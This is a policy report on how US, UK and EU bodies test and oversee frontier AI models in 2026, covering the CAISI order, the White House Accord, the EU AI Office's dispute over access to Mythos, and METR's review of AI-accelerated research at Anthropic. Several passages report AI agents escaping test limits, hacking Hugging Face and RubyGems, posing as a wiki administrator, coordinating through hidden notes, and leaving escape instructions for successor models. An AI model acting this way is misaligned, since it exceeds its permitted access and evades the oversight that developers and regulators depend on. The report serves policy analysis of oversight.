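This example assumes a threshold of 60 out of 100 on the cyber benchmark, because the real threshold is secret. Linnaeus scores 15. Its biology score makes no difference under the order, because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. The NSA's director therefore has no basis for calling Linnaeus a covered frontier model. The provisions for 30 days of access and for trusted partners don't apply, and the company can release the model the next morning.

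CAISSI could still test Linnaeus if the company agreed, because biosecurity is in CAISSI's mandate. The gap is in the order, and a company that deals with both bodies might never notice it. But a company that treats the NSA's decision as the government's verdict on safety could conclude that its model isn't dangerous because the order doesn't cover it.

Suppose instead that Linnaeus does AI research, designing experiments and training its own successor, and again scores 15. No federal text mentions this risk, so CAISI would have to cover it under its general power to assess capabilities. I find this case less realistic than the biological one, because a model that can write and debug research code would probably also be good at finding software flaws, and might well pass the cyber threshold. Even then, the order would direct officials to assess only its hacking ability.

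### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by August 1, but the White House would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. By then, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit in Washington, had asked the president to release it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

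Press reports disagree about whether the framework is wider than the order. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as a way to test models' hacking abilities. Nolan wrote that it reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present "national security risks". Biological weapons are a national security risk, so Linnaeus might qualify under that wording. But a person familiar with the White House briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either criterion. The administration has published no wider threshold, and the cyber threshold in the June order is still the only one with a public legal basis.

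The framework seems narrower than the order in another respect. Nolan's sources said it appeared to leave out open-weight models, which the order does not exclude. Leaving them out spares smaller American developers some trouble, though some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. The exclusion also covers the Chinese models that worry Washington most. CAISSI can test these, as it did GLM-5.2, but only after their release.

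Nolan also reported that companies should submit models in nearly finished form, and that their employees would have limited access to the models during the review. The limited access could briefly restrict internal use, but only of a model that a company has chosen to submit and is about to launch.

The secrecy may also affect testers in other countries. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could limit AISI's testing, which relies on early access to American models.

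### The White House Accord

After the summer's hacking incidents, the administration turned to the companies. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should ensure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
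- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees all this and receives the reports.

Unlike the June order, the Accord covers biology and chemistry, applies during training as well as at release, and includes models that act against their developers' intentions. A company that kept its promise would have to monitor Linnaeus.

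But private parties do the monitoring. The auditors report to the company's board, and the Accord does not assign any government body to read their reports. The Accord creates no new legal duties, though several states have passed their own laws. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, has not signed the Accord.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The Accord's text allows that laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

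### The Super Intelligence Force

At the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force chaired by the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027.

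At its first official meeting, the task force commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the council will evaluate three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

The last of these is probably the closest the administration has come to asking a public body to study loss of control. But the phrase could refer to whether people can control a model, who may control it, or who is accountable when it does harm. The council's task is to write a report, so unless the task force then assigns someone to keep monitoring the risk, nobody will be required to do so.

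On December 3 the task force met the six companies again and agreed dates for the Accord, which had none. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the list:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

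The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every December deadline by signing a contract and publishing a plan. The statement also described the controls on alignment quite narrowly. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, their purpose is to ensure that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways". The controls might not cover a model that deceived its developers or sabotaged their safety research without breaking into anything.

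### What the new texts add

The texts of 2026 fill some of the omissions in CAISSI's mandate, mostly by assigning work to companies and advisers.

| Risk | CAISSI's mission | June order | Accord | Advisers' report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Named | Basis for designation | Named | Named |
| Biological or chemical attack | Named | Absent | Named | Biosecurity and dual-use applications |
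| Loss of control | Possible, as a "demonstrable" risk | Absent | In part | Probably, under "model control" |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Possible, as a capability | Absent | Not named | Not named |

None of these texts names dependence on chatbots, economic disruption, misuse of AI by the US government itself or interaction among AI systems. Yet one of the summer's incidents involved such interaction. According to OpenAI's researchers, agents struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, and ended up sharing partial exploits and dividing the work. Auditors could examine such behaviour under the heading of alignment, but they are not required to.

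### The case for voluntary testing

The administration mainly argues that heavier rules would slow American AI. In the June order, Trump wrote that his government would "refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents cybersecurity and American leadership as aims that go together. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also praised working with the companies instead of regulating them.

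The approach has practical advantages. Mythos had just made the danger of cyberattacks urgent, and evaluators can measure that danger better than most other risks. Voluntary agreements are also quick. The administration went from the Accord to dated commitments in just over two months, and Congress rarely passes a law that fast. Congress can still legislate if the commitments fail.

The arrangement's weakness is that it depends entirely on companies whose own controls had just failed. Three of the Accord's six signatories had disclosed that models had reached systems they were not supposed to access. Secrecy makes the arrangement harder to defend, even to people who dislike regulation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the unpublished framework a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than the Biden administration's approach.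 Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, where people can question it. She is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put it there.

### The case for a wider centre

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo that uses figures from mid-2025, is the fullest proposal for widening CAISI's mandate. It calls for an enlarged centre, "CAISI+", with an explicit mandate for large-scale risks. The centre would test models for dangerous abilities, deception and power-seeking, and fund research on keeping AI under control.

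It would also issue warnings. The director would by law be the president's principal adviser on AI risks, and could put assessments in the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of senior security officials. The case for this warning role looks stronger after Mythos. Less than a year after the memo warned of "strategic surprise" from AI, the White House was improvising a task force.

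The memo puts the cost at $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Security is much of the difficulty. Some tests require a full copy of the model, which a foreign government might try to steal, so the centre would need computers that can withstand attacks by other states. Without them, it could not safely hold the models it most needs to examine. It would need a modest number of chips, perhaps 128 to 512.

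The Federation justifies this spending by arguing that self-reporting and occasional consultations with industry can't replace independent testing when public safety is at stake. It made a similar point about the June order in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objecting to reliance on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

A wider mandate would settle whether the centre's work covers loss of control, which the word "demonstrable" leaves unclear. It would do less to secure access to models, because the memo recommends only that the White House study whether the centre needs legal powers, such as a right to examine models or to demand documents after an incident. If CAISI+ had existed in April 2026 without those powers, it could have warned the president about Mythos only if Anthropic had chosen to share the model. Companion chatbots and job losses would probably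 remain outside its mandate, since the memo concentrates on catastrophes.

IFP has gone further on AI that speeds up AI research. It proposes that Congress fund CAISSI with at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly. It also proposes legislation on incident reporting, whistleblower protection and transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated research.

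## The EU AI Office and its access to models

AISI and CAISI can examine an unreleased model only if the company agrees. The EU AI Office, which is part of the EU's executive, the European Commission, can demand access to general-purpose models on the EU market and fine companies that refuse. The AI Act of 2024 gave it these powers, but they took effect only on 2 August 2026. Before then, the Commission spent months asking Anthropic for access to Mythos, a model whose hacking skill had alarmed US officials, while AISI was among the first bodies outside the US to test it.

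### What the Act assigns to the Office

The Act gives the AI Office special responsibility for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Such a risk must arise specifically from capabilities at the level of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the models.

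This definition is hard to apply to a new model, so the Act uses computing power as a rough substitute. It presumes that a model belongs in the category if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the parameters to 200 billion raises the total to about 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it. A developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category even though it exceeds the threshold, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold if it is unusually capable.

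Companies that make these models must evaluate them, reduce their systemic risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Every company that signs its safety chapter must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

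The Code also requires signatories to look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Under this clause, a company could examine dependence on chatbots as a risk to public health, or mass unemployment as a risk to society. But the company is the first to judge whether such a risk is systemic, and if it finds none, it does not have to test further.

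The Act's introductory text, which guides interpretation but isn't binding, gives more examples, including models that copy themselves or train other models, harmful bias, and a single event that sets off a chain reaction across a whole city or industry. The European Commission listed threats to fundamental rights alongside the Code's four risks in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

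On paper, this mandate is wider than AISI's or CAISI's. It includes bias, which Peter Kyle removed from AISI's focus by letter. The EU would have to amend a law to do the same. It also covers "reasonably foreseeable" harm, while CAISI's national security tests focus on "demonstrable" risks. The Act names loss of control as a concern in the same introductory text, whereas an American official has to infer that concern.

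The Office's mandate covers only the most capable models, and the Act excludes military uses. Companies do most of the assessing themselves, and the Office checks their work. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

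### The 2026 amendments

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. It gave the Office more responsibility for systems built on AI models, such as chatbots, but did not change its mandate over the models themselves.

The Office already had powers over an AI system when one company made both the system and its model. It now has exclusive authority over these systems, and over those where the system and model were made by different companies in the same group. It also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75*, an annotated copy of the new text, lists exceptions that remain under national authorities, including AI in products under EU safety law and certain systems provided by police, border agencies and financial institutions.

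Legislators also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, if the maker intends this or fails to take adequate precautions. The Office enforces the ban for the systems it supervises.

The Office has more work but no guaranteed funding for it. The amending law says the Commission "should allocate adequate" staff, funds and technical resources, subject to the usual budget process.

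### Powers over models

The Office has three main powers over companies that make general-purpose models. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes them as steps of increasing severity:

1. The Office can require documents and information.
2. If these are not enough, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
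3. It can require the company to reduce a risk and, in the most serious cases, to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it.

Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

The Commission has unusually broad powers to evaluate models. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can ask for a model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the company can't learn which tests they run. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market during an investigation if there is initial evidence that the company has broken the Act.

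AISI has no comparable power. But the Act doesn't require the Office to test every model before release, whereas AISI tries to do this with the models it can access. The Office reviews documents first and examines the model itself when it has a reason to.

### The dispute over Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and shared it with selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding software flaws before attackers do. The first partners were mainly American, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. EU officials started asking for access that spring. Leodex's *ENISA negotiates Mythos AI access amid US export controls* (2026) reports at least four discussions between Anthropic and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, from April to mid-June.

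In May, thirty members of the European Parliament, from six political groups, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, calling for ENISA to get the model. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing on 6 May, but the company declined, citing short notice. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told the committee that talks with Anthropic had not led to access, according to LaCasse in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

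Commission officials then went to San Francisco to ask in person. They met Anthropic on 29 May, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. That weekend, the company told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) made the offer public on 1 June.

Pisonero Hernández reported in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that the two sides had not yet agreed on how to guarantee "secure access" on the European side. According to Heise, they were also negotiating how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems while European officials used the model.

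In mid-June the US government ordered Anthropic to take offline its newer model, Mythos 5, and Fable 5, a more restricted version released three days earlier. The government cited a claimed jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards). The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, so even Anthropic's staff outside the US lost access, and the company disabled both worldwide. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to general use, but Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

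On 1 July the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", as MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported. ENISA still did not have the model when the AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August. On 10 September a Commission spokesperson said that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it.

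ENISA may use the model only for defence, and it did not get the latest version, Mythos 5.1. A source told Techzine that AISI did not get that version either. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) points out that nobody has said which safeguards are active in ENISA's copy. If that copy is heavily restricted, tests of it could understate what an attacker could do with a less restricted one.

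OpenAI was much quicker to provide access. In May it offered the Commission access to a model with advanced cyber skills, while Anthropic was still withholding its own. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA later received GPT-5.6-Cyber. ENISA then got GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. The Next Web contrasts that week with the five months between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos and ENISA's tests.

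The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic. OpenAI had already released Astra, whereas Anthropic has never made Mythos generally available, and the US government caused part of the delay. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to look more helpful than its rival. Even so, OpenAI's offer in May shows that a company could cooperate before the law required it to.

### Why access took so long

Until August 2026, the main problem was that the Office could not force companies to hand over their models, even though they had been legally required to assess systemic risks since August 2025. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said in May that the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos, if needed, once the enforcement powers began. The Office can now require access to models that companies sell in the EU.

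The AI Office's mandate may still not cover Mythos, because the AI Act applies to companies "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", according to the scope clause in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company that offers a model only to American customers has a good argument that the Act doesn't apply. The model could still endanger Europeans if someone used it to attack a hospital in Lyon. Only a change to the Act could close this mandate gap with certainty.

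It is less clear whether Mythos fell into this gap. Sharing a model with European partners might count as placing it on the market, even without a general release. The Commission never had to argue the point in public, because Anthropic agreed to share the model. Neither side has said that the Commission used its legal powers, and ENISA, the agency that got the model, does not enforce the Act. The Next Web therefore seems too generous in calling ENISA's access one of the first clear examples of the system the Act was designed to create.

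The American order created a second access gap that EU law could not have closed, because even with its full powers the AI Office could not have released Anthropic from the order. The Office's strongest threat is to bar a model from the European market, which would put little pressure on a company whose own government has already forbidden it to supply the model there.

Some of the delay occurred because the EU still had to set up a secure way to use the model when Anthropic made its offer. The Commission and ENISA are now working on common arrangements for access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform that they are building with the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They expect the platform to be ready by the end of 2026, and it should shorten the next negotiation.

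The Office is also short of staff. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, reports that Virkkunen told a member of the Parliament that the Office had more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the 40 had technical backgrounds. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower figure of 36. The non-profit Pour Demain has recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the size of the safety unit.

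This shortage probably did little to delay access to Mythos, since extra staff would not have given the Office a right to the model. It matters more now that the Office has that right, because a full evaluation of one frontier model could occupy much of a unit that size, and the companies release several a year.

### Open-weight models from outside the EU

Like AISI, the Office can test open-weight models without permission, but it may be unable to make the developer act on what it finds.

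In *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels, argues that the text of the AI Act already covers most of the problem with open-source models. The Act exempts these models from some duties, but not if they pose systemic risk. A developer outside the EU that places a model on the European market must also appoint a representative there, so that the Office has somebody to deal with. CEPS thinks the weakness is that a downloadable model keeps spreading, whatever the law requires of its developer.

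Suppose a laboratory in Asia publishes the weights of a model that is very good at hacking, and appoints no representative. The AI Office writes to the laboratory and gets no reply. It imposes a fine, but the laboratory has no office or bank account in Europe. The AI Office then orders the model withdrawn, and the main download site removes the file. By then thousands of people have copies, and some have posted the file on other sites.

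Authorities in 13 jurisdictions investigated DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, after it launched a model in January 2025. Italy banned its app within 72 hours, but people could still download the model's weights, including from Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing models.

The Act applies to these models, so there is no gap in the mandate. Access is partial, because the weights alone don't show what data the developer used or what its own safety tests found. But the bigger problem is enforcement, and neither a wider mandate nor better access would solve it.

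CEPS proposes that the Office be able to evaluate models' hacking abilities itself, without relying on what developers report. It also proposes that the EU place legal duties on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, because most model downloads pass through them. These duties could keep a dangerous model out of much ordinary software, since European companies and public agencies rely on these platforms, though a determined criminal would find a copy elsewhere. CEPS estimated in June 2026 that open models were about six months behind closed ones, which would leave defenders little time to prepare for an open model as capable as Mythos.

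### Enforcement since August

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Most of the questions concerned safety and copyright, a Commission spokesman said in AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Companies whose models pose systemic risk got additional questions about their duties.

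That summer's hacking incidents gave the Office something more specific to investigate. OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the Commission before making the incidents public, according to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a report by Euronews. In November the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

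In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not send the Office the report that the Act requires. The EU at least has a reporting duty, which the UK lacks, but the duty helps the Office only if companies expect a penalty for not reporting. The Office has not announced a penalty for OpenAI.

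On 11 September, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November, however, the Commission had announced no restriction, recall or fine under these powers. That month, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the Parliament and several researchers, wrote to EU leaders to ask for evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also wanted the EU to be able to check companies' claims independently, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

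Four months is early to call this a failure. Christoph compares the Office with the Commission team that enforces the EU's law on online platforms. That team opened formal proceedings against X within months of gaining its powers but fined nobody in the first year. It also had more staff than the Office and years of experience with competition cases.

The Office already looks at more than cyberattacks. In November it briefed an advisory forum on AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, and the forum discussed whether to give advice on AI companions. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, doubts that market restrictions would do enough about incidents like those of the summer, because a company can say it has shut down one model and is using another. He suggests that regulators could instead require specific precautions, such as cutting off a model's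 internet access until the company has fixed the problem. Legal experts disagree about whether the Office could require this for a model that a company is still testing.

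## Models used inside the companies that build them

The uncertainty about models still in testing extends well beyond the EU. AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, and some models are never released. Yet most of the rules described so far apply only once a company puts a model on the market. In November 2026 an outside evaluator concluded that AI was probably speeding up research at Anthropic. As far as is publicly known, no government body has seen all the evidence behind that conclusion.

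### Why the rules begin at release

AI laws borrow from product safety law, in which most of a maker's duties begin when it offers a product for sale. This makes sense for products such as toasters, because a prototype endangers few people outside the workshop and may soon be redesigned. A sale also has a clear date, whereas a model in development changes constantly and may be abandoned. Legislators also wait because they want scientists to be free to experiment.

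An unreleased frontier model can do far more harm than an unreleased household appliance. For example, a thief who copied the model's weights would have all its abilities without the monitoring that the company applies to its customers.

The model could also do damage by itself. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the House of Commons science committee to the AI minister, says that in July 2026 several OpenAI agents got round the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In another incident, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki to collaborate on tasks, and sometimes posed as its administrator. Moody wrote in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) that OpenAI seemed to have known about this for many months before disclosing it.

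AI that speeds up AI research is harder for outsiders to notice, because it may leave no victim to complain. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Washington think tank IFP, describes two ways such AI could be dangerous. It could make threats arrive sooner, leaving less time to build defences, and it could reduce the share of the work that people oversee. In the paper's worst case, a jump in ability as large as Mythos would come every week or even every day. The paper also cites a report that an OpenAI model, during a cybersecurity test, left instructions for future models on how to escape containment. The contents of those notes are still unclear, but a model in charge of building its successor would have much better opportunities to pass something on.

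They also worry, more speculatively, that the models a company keeps for itself could become far more capable than those the public can use. This might give the company a large advantage in business, hacking or persuasion.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic openly uses AI to build AI, and its *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. More code doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, however. In May 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's first assessment that year of the risk from automated research, in the company's February risk report, and found its conclusion poorly supported. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of its model, and METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions.

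METR then examined Anthropic much more closely. From 12 August to 29 October, staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. The internal data METR saw included the computing power used for training, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model, according to METR's list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

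METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On the main published measurement, an index that combines scores from many tests, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR saw more than one possible reason for the difference. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

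Mowshowitz argues that the scores of released models alone are consistent with Mythos being a single jump in an otherwise unchanged pace of progress, but that the internal scores of unreleased models rule this out. According to Fist and colleagues, independent testing by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as late as August. A government that relied on released models could therefore have missed the change.

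### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether the report's findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but it warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

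Despite the redactions, the published scores support the estimate that progress has roughly doubled. But Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI are missing. According to Mowshowitz, METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration is missing too. Readers have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

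Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted material. Her estimate of how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers shows how much an outsider has to assume. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. For the total to double from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, so the work on methods must go three times as fast.

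Cotra allowed for a speed-up of two to three times. She assumed that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally in finding better methods, so labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Because good ideas get harder to find, she raised her estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve, so her estimate may be close, but she had to guess at proportions that an inspector could have asked the company for.

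### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that it already had.

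On 10 November Anthropic amended the S-1 to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

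Anthropic set the threshold and decided when it had been met. The securities regulator was the only public authority that received the announcement as part of its ordinary work, and its job is to check that investors are properly informed, not to judge whether a model is safe.

### A different answer from Google

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly accelerated its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

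The two companies may have had different experiences, but they also used different indexes, and Google chose which of its figures to publish. Google's position became less clear in late November, when The News International reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. A government would need comparable data from both companies to tell whether the whole industry was speeding up.

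### Who could demand the evidence

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for METR's full report on 27 November. The company refused a week later. Its head of UK and Ireland wrote that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). She broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify.

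Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. His reply, Byrne (2026), *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that will keep it confidential. Commons committees can formally order people to produce documents but have little means of enforcing such an order, especially against a foreign company.

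The US Congress has a stronger tool, the subpoena, and Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. So far members have mostly written letters. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* that 51 House Democrats signed letters after the summer's hacking incidents, asking the two companies to explain what had happened and calling for hearings.

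The US government briefly collected information of this kind. In January 2024 it used the Defense Production Act, which lets it demand information from industry, to gather details of frontier AI development in private. It proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but, as Fist and colleagues note, never finalised it. If it had, US officials might have had some legal claim to information about unreleased models by the time METR arrived at Anthropic.

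### Voluntary tests before release

The British and American testing bodies examine some models before release. On 3 December 2026 the UK government said that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment", in an answer published as UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). "Deployment" could mean public release, in which case a company's own staff may have been using a model for some time before AISI examines it. Developers also do not always take part. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to AISI.

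The government was answering a question from David Reed, a Conservative MP, about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. The answer did not say whether AISI had tested that model. Pausing a release doesn't by itself stop a company from using the model internally, and it delays the event around which governments usually schedule their tests.

The American review under the June 2026 order has the same weakness, because it can cover a model still in development only if the developer volunteers it ahead of a planned release. The White House Accord applies during training, but its auditors report to company boards.

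In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for a study of whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. METR had much better access than any public rule guarantees to a government, but the companies gave it voluntarily, as part of a pilot.

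### The EU's exclusions

The EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Under a recital in the Act's non-binding introduction, the duties on general-purpose models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes", as long as those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

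Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to write most of the code for its next chatbot. The company could call this an internal process, and the AI Office could answer that the work is essential to a product. Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 support the Office, because they treat internal use of that kind as placing a model on the market. The company would have a better case if the model only helped researchers explore ideas that might never lead to a product.

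Once a model with systemic risk is on sale, the Act requires its developer to assess risks from the model's development as well as its use. The AI Office could therefore ask Anthropic how it built a model that it sells in Europe, and fine it for refusing to answer. This probably gives the Office the best legal claim of any government body to evidence like METR's. The claim is much less certain to cover test scores and forecasts for models that Anthropic has not released.

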